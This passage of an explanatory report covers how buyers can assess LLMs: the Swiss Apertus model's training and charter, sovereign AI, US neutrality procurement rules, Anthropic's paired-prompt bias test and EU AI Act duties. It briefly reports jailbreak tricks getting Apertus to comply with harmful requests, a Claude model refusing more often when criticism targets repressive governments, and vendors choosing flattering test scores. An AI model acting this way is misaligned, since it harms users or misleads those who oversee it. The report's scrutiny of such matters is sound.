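where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it, Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Apertus skipped about 2% of tokens, or roughly ten in a passage of 500. When the model later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess tends to lead it away from the original.

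The gaps must fall in the same places each time the passage appears, or the model would eventually learn every token. The training program therefore sets them with a fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens.

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the model the start of each passage and measured how much of the next 500 tokens it reproduced in order. The average overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, however often a passage appeared in the training data, and about the same for passages that did not appear at all. The developers report no loss of performance on other tasks.

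The method failed for 22 of the 10,672 passages, as each of the 22 had an overlap of at least 0.7. They came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible, which also appear on many websites. A different line break changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so the model can learn the words left out of one copy from another. None of these works is a copyright problem, but the method could fail in the same way for a recent song lyric that many sites have copied.

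### What the licence filter cost

For post-training, the developers removed datasets whose licences were unclear, barred commercial use or required users to share their own work on the same terms. They measured the effect on performance by taking a partly trained Apertus 8B and post-training it on a popular collection called Tulu 3, with and without the licence filter.

The filter lowered the score on MMLU's exam questions from 53.8% to 39.1%. Under stricter scoring it fell from 51.3% to 25.3%, no better than guessing among four answers. Part of the fall in the stricter score is probably due to answers in the wrong format, since the more lenient score fell less. Accuracy on questions about Switzerland fell only from 59.0% to 57.9%, and the score on a test of resistance to common misconceptions rose from 48.6% to 51.8%. In this experiment, the licence filter harmed performance much more clearly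 than goldfish loss did. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Apertus, measured the effect of respecting opt-outs on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, though performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

### Languages

About 60% of Apertus's pretraining text is English, and the rest covers 1,811 languages. Many of these have very little text, because the developers kept most languages in the proportions found on the web. They applied quality filters only to the 20 or so largest languages. Text in the smaller languages is therefore free of those filters' biases but includes more low-quality material from the web.

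The developers chose a tokeniser from the French company Mistral because, of the four compared, the number of tokens it needed for the same text varied least across 55 languages. Individual languages can still fare badly despite a good average. For example, Mistral's Tekken family, which includes this tokeniser, needs a very large number of extra tokens for Khmer.

In post-training, the developers gave special attention to Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. They prepared nearly 47,000 examples, including dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the varieties apart. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, the larger Apertus model scored 37.3 for translating Sursilvan, one of the varieties, into German, compared with 28.0 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For translating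 German into Sursilvan, Apertus scored only 15.2 and Llama 11.9, so a canton could use Apertus more safely to read letters in Sursilvan than to answer them.

Apertus may now translate much better into Romansh. *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article in the Swiss trade magazine Persönlich, reports this improvement and attributes it partly to a translation system from the language's umbrella organisation.

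### A charter of Swiss values

The developers also wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 articles on how the model should behave. They drew on values they associate with the Swiss constitution, such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Many of the articles cover accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm, and would suit any country. Article 7 is more distinctively Swiss. Under it, the model should build consensus, prefer local solutions and encourage gradual rather than radical change.

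To test public support, the developers asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and an ETH laboratory, whether a chatbot should follow each article. On average, 97.3% of non-neutral answers were in favour. The lowest figure was 92.6%, for the article against giving licensed professional advice.

Few people would object to a chatbot being accurate and polite, so this near-unanimity isn't very informative. A second task, in which participants ranked the articles by importance, is more useful. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first by a wide margin, and Article 7, the most Swiss part of the charter, among the lowest. They accepted Article 7 but seem to have cared more about getting correct answers.

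The developers used the charter at several points in training. The first stage of post-training included 226 questions and answers about it, out of about four million examples. For the next stage, the developers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to pick out prompts that people answer differently depending on their ideology. After adding prompts from two other collections, they had 72,698 controversial prompts, or 16% of the total. Qwen's choices matched human labels 73% of the time, so some political prompts probably went through the ordinary process, which used a general-purpose scoring model instead of the charter.

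Five models from Meta and Alibaba then wrote answers to the controversial prompts, and an early version of Apertus wrote ten more for each. Qwen3-32B read the whole charter and rated every answer from 1 to 9. Because a model gives some probability to each rating, the developers calculated

Score = Σ k × p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of rating k. If Qwen gave a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 6, the score would be 7.1. Qwen also compared the top answers in pairs. The developers converted the results into rewards by comparing each answer with Apertus's own ten. An answer that scored at least as well as eight of them earned 0.8, and training made highly rewarded answers more likely.

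A Chinese company's model therefore interpreted the Swiss charter. This matters because post-training made an earlier Qwen model strongly favour China in Bladon and Bent's experiment. The charter may have limited any such influence by specifying what Qwen should reward, but its clauses leave room for judgement. To check Qwen's scoring, the developers had it make a good answer progressively worse and confirmed that it could rank the results. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but the developers would need a different test to find out whether Swiss people agree with its ratings of good answers.

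### Whose values a national charter represents

Switzerland has four national languages, 26 cantons and several religious traditions, and 163 volunteers can't represent them all. Even a random sample of that size would include only about one Romansh speaker. The survey also asked about general principles, which people agree on more easily than specific cases. A harder test would show residents from each language region two answers about a disputed referendum and check whether they preferred the one that Qwen scored higher.

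Consensus and gradual change also favour some people over others. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in a national vote in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971, and a court ordered the last canton to accept it in 1990. A suffrage campaigner in the 1960s might not have wanted a model that preferred local solutions and gradual change. Many Swiss people value these preferences, but they are political positions, just as the political centre is in Fisher and colleagues' account of neutrality.

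The charter is at least public, so critics can dispute its wording, and the developers plan to invite other institutions to revise it. A buyer can also change how the charter applies by editing the recommended system prompt, which includes a summary of it. The same prompt tells the model to write German without the letter ß, as the Swiss do. A publisher in Germany would want to remove that instruction, since ß is standard there.

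### Results against other models in 2025

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional exam questions, 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| Common sense, 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 48.1 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Following instructions in English | 75.2 | 86.0 | 72.8 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
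| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| Programming | 47.0 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 75.6 | 73.6 |

*Scores in per cent after post-training, from Hernández-Cano and colleagues. The first three models are fully open and the last two are open-weight.*

Apertus led the other fully open models in regional knowledge, but OLMo, an American model less than half its size, was better at mathematics and following English instructions. Llama and Qwen were far ahead of Apertus on most tasks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had received extra reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, and Apertus had not yet, so designing it to comply with the law is only one possible reason for the gap.

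The American model Llama also scored seven points higher than Apertus on the Apertus developers' own test of knowledge about Switzerland, so a national model isn't always the best choice for questions about its country.

Apertus was less safe than some other fully open models. Apertus 70B complied with 10% of harmful requests made directly and 36% of those that used common tricks to get around its training, compared with 5% and 9% for EuroLLM. The developers did not try to make Apertus resist such tricks, because anyone with the weights can undo its safeguards. They also supply no output filter, so an organisation that offers Apertus to the public would need to add a guardrail.

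### Who uses it now

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio as well as text, and has an optional reasoning mode. People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), but its developers knew of only about 70 outside deployments. Version 2.0 should follow in 2027.

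The best-known user of Apertus is the canton of Ticino, which uses it to translate official documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that a local company, Artificialy, trained the smaller model further for this job. The canton's migration office handles personal papers in many languages and can't easily send them to a commercial service. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament debates for politicians who have changed their positions (CSCS, 2026).

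Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had not used Apertus for any client when Swissinfo asked, but it had tested the model in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 followed instructions better than the earlier version and was more likely to respond that it lacked information, but it still kept to its sources less well than commercial models. It gave one wrong answer about Zurich's population partly because the search software had not found the latest figure.

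An engineer at Artificialy estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. The gap matters less for translating a residence permit than for an agent that must plan and carry out a long task. On such tasks, Artificialy still finds version 1.5 behind other open-weight models.

The developers are also looking for new training material. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that, under an agreement announced in September 2026, they will receive feedback that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, choose to share. Feedback from real users could be a useful check on Qwen's judgements, although people who choose a privacy-focused assistant may not be typical of the country's population.

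### What full openness lets a buyer check

A buyer can often look up facts about Apertus that they would have to guess about a closed model. For example, the data recipe shows that all the English web text in the last fifth of pretraining had passed the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, the collection in which Deas and colleagues found almost no African American Language. An American school could therefore decide to test Apertus on that dialect before buying.

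Researchers can also test the copies saved during training to see when an opinion appeared, or train a small model with one filter removed. Repeating the whole training run is much harder, since training the larger model took up to 4,096 processors.

Apertus is open, but Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that it reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. Its openness is also limited in post-training, where some of the answers came from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can read those answers, but the two companies haven't published the data that shaped them.

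Building a model to comply with the law also doesn't guarantee that using it is legal. The project's older website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, described Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the AI Act's requirements. The current one, *Open weights, open data, open science*, uses "Responsible at Scale" instead, and in describing version 1.5 the project promises to respect opt-outs only "where possible". The new wording doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but a buyer should rely on the documentation for the version it uses. A lawful training process also can't make a particular use lawful, so Ticino still has to handle migrants' papers correctly whichever model translates them.

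### Local hosting, local ownership and local values

Apertus belongs to a wider push for "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a country controls itself. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a July study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that the main sovereign AI offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give countries more control over data and computing, but often change the form of their dependence on American suppliers instead of ending it.

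Local hosting means the model runs on computers inside the country. OpenAI offers this through a programme that had 18 national initiatives by June 2026, about half of them linked to its data-centre project, Stargate. Its partners can adapt the models to local needs but can't inspect or change the underlying systems. They also depend on OpenAI's plans, which can change, as when the company shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

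Hosting data locally doesn't always put it beyond the reach of foreign law. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still applies to them. France has gone further with S3NS, a cloud company controlled by the French defence group Thales. This gives stronger legal protection, but S3NS still relies on Google's technology.

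Control of the model is a separate matter from where it runs, and neither determines whose values it reflects. A Swiss canton choosing a model could have any of these combinations:

| Arrangement | Where it runs | Who can change or withdraw the model | Who shaped its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model in a Swiss data centre | Switzerland | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some local adaptation |
| Qwen on the canton's own server | Switzerland | The canton, for its own copy | Mainly Alibaba |
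| Apertus through a foreign cloud service | Abroad | The cloud provider, for its service | Mainly the Swiss developers |
| Apertus on the canton's own server | Switzerland | The canton, for its own copy | Mainly the Swiss developers |

Even Apertus isn't wholly Swiss, because its developers trained it on Nvidia processors and used Qwen to judge its answers. Full independence would be extremely expensive and may not be worth it. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tabassi (2026) warns that policies pursuing independence can turn into protectionism and waste public money on duplicate projects, and proposes alliances that spread the risk. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly advise governments to keep their options open, for example by using open models, without losing access to the most capable ones.

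India may take a stricter line. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) cites unnamed officials who expect the central government to promote Indian models in critical state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace. The government might also ask some departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models altogether. This was a reported plan in November 2026, not a published rule.

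India's government has approved 20 models from 12 startups, including Sarvam, which trains mainly on Indian data and processes users' speech on Indian servers. A defence ministry may be justified in choosing a weaker model to keep control of its data and supply. One official said some of the Indian models have up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but the report doesn't explain how this was measured. A ministry would need to know how the models perform on its own tasks, since a model that is nearly as good as the leading ones at conversation may be much worse at finding a fault in an aircraft's software.

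India would also have to decide what counts as domestic. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of the smaller companies selling sovereign AI build on foreign technology. If an Indian company retrained Qwen and ran it in Mumbai, a rule based on the supplier's nationality would allow the model, even though it might still answer questions about India's border with China the way Alibaba trained it to.

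## Buying rules in the United States: tests of neutrality

The American government has tried to change how its suppliers' models behave by writing rules on political neutrality into its contracts. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the LLMs that federal agencies buy. The order doesn't cover sales to other customers. But developers often sell the same model to everyone, so a change made to win a federal contract could also affect a newspaper in Kenya that uses the model.

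### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for programmes meant to help under-represented groups. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find them.

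Because the rule about developers' judgements includes the word "intentionally", it excludes much of the bias that comes from training text. OpenAI probably didn't intend GPT-4o to be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, so that difference wouldn't break the rule. A misleading answer in Chinese could still break the truth-seeking principle.

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose one party says crime rose last year, the other says it fell, and the official figures show a fall. A model that gave both claims equal support would look neutral but mislead its users.

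### What vendors have to disclose

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. Its director, Vought (2025), supplied them that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum known as M-26-04. When an agency invites bids for an LLM, it must ask the vendor for four things:

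- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

Large developers usually publish the first three anyway, and a general email inbox is enough for the fourth. A card may include a test of political bias, but it doesn't have to. A vendor could therefore supply all four items without having measured whether its model is neutral.

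Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example if the public will use the model.

| What an agency may ask about | What the answer could tell a buyer |
|---|---|
| System prompts, especially for questions where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation | Whether hidden instructions shape the answers |
| Types of output that filters restrict | Whether a filter, rather than the model, causes a refusal |
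| Training or development outside the United States, with the activity and the country | Whether the product builds on a foreign model |
| Changes made to comply with another government's rules | Whether the model carries another country's restrictions |
| The vendor's bias tests and how it ran them | What the vendor counts as bias |
| Benchmark scores, in some cases for several languages | Whether a good average hides a weak language |
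| Changes made by a vendor that didn't develop the model | Whether the product differs from the one the developer tested |

*Some of the further items in M-26-04; the second column is an interpretation.*

The question about other governments' rules applies to the rules of allies as well as rivals. A developer that altered its model to meet European law would have to disclose this if asked, just as a Chinese developer would for Chinese law. But the question does not cover changes made to satisfy the American government, which a buyer in another country would also want to know about.

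Agencies often buy models through resellers, which may know little about how the developer trained them. Vought accepts that what agencies can learn will then depend on the developer's cooperation. Agencies should, where they can, avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights.

The memorandum applies to new contracts. Agencies should change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and should do so before using any option to extend them. Systems used for national security are exempt. Models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are also exempt, but agencies should still check them against the principles before using them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

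### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. Its first draft of a standard AI clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), went well beyond the memorandum. It banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-American entity had developed or controlled. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles, but left out the exception for judgements that users ask for or can readily find. It also barred models from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's policies.

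GSA published a revised draft on 17 June that no longer mentioned DEI (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). But the duty to be neutral became stricter in one respect because GSA dropped the "commercial efforts" qualifier, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA replaced the ban on foreign models with a duty to maximise the use of models operated in the United States, with room for incidental foreign components (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It also removed the rule that models must produce outputs for all lawful purposes.

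The final text appeared at the end of September and took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

**Neutrality.** The ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements is gone. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity on factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The policy keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but does not include a general duty to be neutral.

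The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) points out that it can also request documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists those principles. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with the problem, but the final clause lets it suspend use at any time. The final clause therefore gives the government more power to act, even though it weakens the contractor's duty.

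**Foreign models.** The final clause still sets requirements for a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had welcomed the June draft's move towards screening foreign ownership according to risk. Under the final text, contractors must normally pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run a model that handles government data. They don't have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for fully open models or openly licensed software components.

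**Open models.** The exception for fully open models only removes the duty to pass the requirements on, and doesn't give contractors general permission to use foreign models. A model is fully open only if its architecture, weights, code and training data are all available for public inspection, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama don't qualify. Apertus might, but its developers publish scripts that rebuild the training data rather than the data itself, and GSA could decide that the scripts aren't enough.

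The exception doesn't depend on neutrality, so an open-weight model with secret training data could score higher on a test of political balance and still not qualify.

Chip maker Nvidia objected that the June draft would place duties on publishers of open models even if they never handled government data. Its external affairs chief wrote that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and the duties now apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. This makes sense for privacy but works less well for neutrality. The company that trained a model, and so did most to shape its political leanings, may have no duties under the contract if it only published the weights.

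### Anthropic's paired prompts

M-26-04 gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. Anthropic published a detailed test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as essays, stories and jokes. The two prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help but take opposing political sides. One might ask why the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and the other why the Republicans' approach is.

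Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both answers for even-handedness, judging whether the model had engaged equally with the two requests and given answers of similar quality. It separately recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
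| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

*Scores that Anthropic reported in November 2025.*

Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it graded its rivals with its own model, Claude. However, two competitors scored higher than Anthropic, and when Anthropic had GPT-5 repeat the grading, it agreed with Claude's grades 92% of the time. The grades therefore don't seem to have strongly favoured Anthropic, although two language models could make the same errors.

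The top four scores are too close to help a buyer choose. Anthropic gave Claude the system prompt from its own chat app but gave GPT-5 none, so some of the differences in scores may come from that prompt. An agency that uses its own system prompt could get different results from any of these models, and the Grok incidents show how far a changed prompt can move a chatbot's political answers.

The scores also go out of date. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026. A buyer who chose that model for its 94% score would need a new test of its replacement.

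### What the score leaves out

If 94% of 1,350 pairs passed, about 80 failed. The score doesn't show which side got the worse answer. A model that gave Republicans the weaker essay in every failed pair could get the same score as one whose failures were split evenly. A buyer should ask for a breakdown of the failures by side and by topic.

Most people who ask about politics don't request an argument for one side. Someone who asks a model to explain rent control leaves the emphasis to the model, and a test built on requests for opposing arguments could miss a slant in that emphasis. The score also doesn't measure truth, since two equally persuasive essays can contain the same number of false claims.

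Anthropic's test covers only Democrats and Republicans in American politics, so it could not have revealed a pattern that the Oversight Board found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% on the test. The model refused far more often when the government being criticised punishes criticism.

Adapting the method to another country means choosing new pairs of requests as well as translating existing ones. American politics has two main parties, so most topics produce an obvious pair. A country with ten parties has 45 possible pairs of parties, and many of its disputes aren't between left and right. In Belgium, a tester might need to compare requests from Flemish and French-speaking parties that agree about taxes but disagree about how much power the regions should have.

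The effect of state-controlled news is one reason to test each language separately, but M-26-04 requires agencies to compare scores across languages only "in some instances". That may be enough for a tool that only English-speaking staff use, but not for a public service that answers in Spanish or Chinese.

### Can neutrality be a contract term?

Critics object mainly that nobody has defined the standard. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, and three other organisations argued that the June draft used terms such as "objectivity" without explaining how developers should implement or measure them. The law firm Baker Botts made a similar point about the March draft in *GSA's New AI Clause*, and warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require such tests.

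The final clause drops the list of principles, which answers part of this objection, but it still doesn't define "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that governments should evaluate models for bias, but that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

Supporters can reply that contracts often rely on broad standards, such as reasonable care, because nobody can list every case in advance. Agencies can also adapt the principles to the job. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. This is a fair defence of some flexibility, but courts have had centuries to work out what reasonable care means, and no comparable body of decisions exists for neutral answers from a language model.

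Contractors also complain that they can't control how someone else's model behaves. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a procurement coalition that wrote that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The data company Palantir called it irrational to make a platform responsible for everything another developer's model does. The "reasonable efforts" standard answers much of this, since a contractor can meet it without guaranteeing the result. The law professor Jessica Tillipman welcomed the final text but took the changes as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was.

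The memorandum also relies heavily on what vendors report about themselves. A vendor can choose the topics, the grader and the version of the model, then publish the most flattering score. The GSA clause provides a check by letting the government test the system in the form its staff use.

GSA's March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass the test, but it stops them from showing that the test is unfair, too. An agency could publish its method, grading rules and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret. It could also have the test run by an outside body or by CAISI, which has already measured how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

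The most serious worry is that officials will use neutrality rules to favour their own opinions. EPIC and its partners warned that vague standards could push developers to change their models to suit an administration's political aims. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which joined EPIC's comments, thinks the final clause reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The American rules are much narrower than China's because they cover only what the government buys, whereas Chinese developers must meet content rules before they can offer a chatbot to the public. The American principles also don't prescribe answers on particular subjects. Still, a company with large federal contracts might avoid answers that officials dislike even if no one orders it to, and outsiders would find that hard to prove. Publishing the tests and the reasons for each suspension would make political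 pressure easier to detect.

Existing contracts are a smaller problem. A long contract signed before December 2025 may have no bias terms until the agency wants to extend it. Supporters can reasonably answer that a government shouldn't abruptly rewrite agreed terms, and that AI contracts tend to come up for renewal quickly.

A contract term is strongest when both sides can check whether the model meets it. "The model must be neutral" leaves the parties to argue later about what "neutral" means. A contract could instead require the model to pass 95% of an agreed set of paired prompts, with named graders and a way to challenge their decisions. The buyer would still be choosing a political standard by selecting the prompts, but the vendor would know what it had promised.

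### Questions a private buyer could reuse

Most of the memorandum's further questions would suit a company, a university or a government outside the United States. A buyer could ask for the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, the origin of the base model, and any changes a reseller made. It should broaden the question about foreign rules to cover every government, including its own and that of the United States. Vendors that sell to federal agencies may already have answers, so asking should take little effort.

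The request for bias tests needs more adapting. A broadcaster in Nairobi would learn little from a bias score based on questions about American healthcare. It could ask whether the vendor has tested the model in Swahili on Kenyan parties and land disputes, and request the prompts and failed answers as well as the score.

Zava recommends that private buyers also copy parts of the GSA clause. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the contractor identifies a material change that worsens truthfulness or weakens safeguards, it must report the change within seven days. That report can arrive after the change has reached users, so a buyer that handles election news might negotiate for advance notice.

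A small company won't have GSA's bargaining power. A reseller can't control when the developer retires a model, so if another company withdraws the model, the clause only requires the contractor to tell the government within five business days of hearing about it and do its best to arrange access to the successor. The right to test a replacement is of little use to a buyer that has no test ready, so the broadcaster should write its Swahili prompts before it signs.

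## What European law requires and lets a buyer see

The American neutrality rules apply only when the government is the customer. The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who supplies an AI model or system in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. It makes developers publish some information about their training data and gives companies that build on a model a right to more information, but it doesn't require political balance.

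### Developer, builder and user

Suppose Lisbon's employment office wants software that ranks job applications, and a Portuguese company builds it on one of OpenAI's models. Under the EU AI Act, OpenAI is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's nearest term for a foundation model. The software company is the provider of an AI system. The employment office is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system in its work.

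| Role | Main duties now | Added later for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | Agree in writing what information and help the builder will get |
| Builder of the product | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark generated content so that software can detect it | Use suitable data, document and test the system, show that it complies |
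| User | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | Follow the instructions, have people oversee the system, keep its logs |

Builders and users must also help their staff learn to use AI competently. High-risk uses carry the heaviest duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among these uses, so the Lisbon tool would be high-risk, but a chatbot that gives a library's opening hours would not.

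An organisation can be both builder and user. If the employment office wrote its own tool using OpenAI's programming interface, it would have the duties of both.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were not ready.

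| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission's power to fine those developers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive personal data to test for bias | In force since 27 July 2026, under strict conditions |
| Duty to disclose AI chatbots and deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
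| Machine-readable marks on generated content | In force; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If a private employer's recruitment tool is already on the market when the rules start, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as the one in Lisbon, must comply by August 2030.

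The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. By March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Critics have also faulted the pace and funding of the Commission's enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a regulator has checked a model that is on sale.

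### What a developer owes a company that builds on its model

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must give builders enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The Commission's *General FAQ* on these models explains that this documentation includes the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the technical details needed for integration, and the type, origin and curation of the training data.

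Curation includes filtering, so the Portuguese company has good grounds to ask OpenAI how it filtered its data. It may not get a detailed answer, because the Act protects trade secrets. The required documentation also leaves out much of what American agencies can request under M-26-04, such as system prompts and changes made for other governments. Developers must describe any methods they have for detecting bias in the data, but in a separate file that only authorities can demand.

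Free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category. A company that builds on a smaller open-weight model may therefore have no right to an explanation of the model's training data. The company can test the weights freely, but the tests won't show which newspapers the developer collected.

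Builders who think a developer's documentation is inadequate can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. An ordinary user such as the employment office has no direct right to the documentation, so it should ask the software company to agree in the contract to provide a copy.

### The public summary of training content

Every developer of a general-purpose model, open or closed, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that the summary must contain. Developers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If they train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change it.

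| Subject | What the template asks for | What a buyer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | A description of the languages in the data | How much text each language or country supplied |
| Sources | The names of large public datasets, and the largest 10% of the web domains that the developer crawled itself | Which sites supplied the text inside a public dataset |
| Filters | How the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Which quality filters chose the rest of the text |
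| Generated data | The models that produced it, if they are on the market | Which answers the developer rewarded in post-training |

*The template's main fields; the last column is an interpretation.*

"Portuguese" in the language field would be little help to the Lisbon office. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so a model could handle Brazilian CVs and employment law far better than Portuguese ones. The size field is also vague, because its middle option for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens.

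The list of domains has a large gap, because a developer that uses a public dataset built from Common Crawl can name the dataset without listing its sites. Even a full list wouldn't reveal most state-coordinated text, because so much of it is on ordinary commercial sites.

The field for generated data may be the most useful. If it lists Qwen or GPT, a buyer knows which model's bias the product may have inherited.

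### How three developers' summaries compare

AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries and graded 64. Apertus, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4 show the range of results.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
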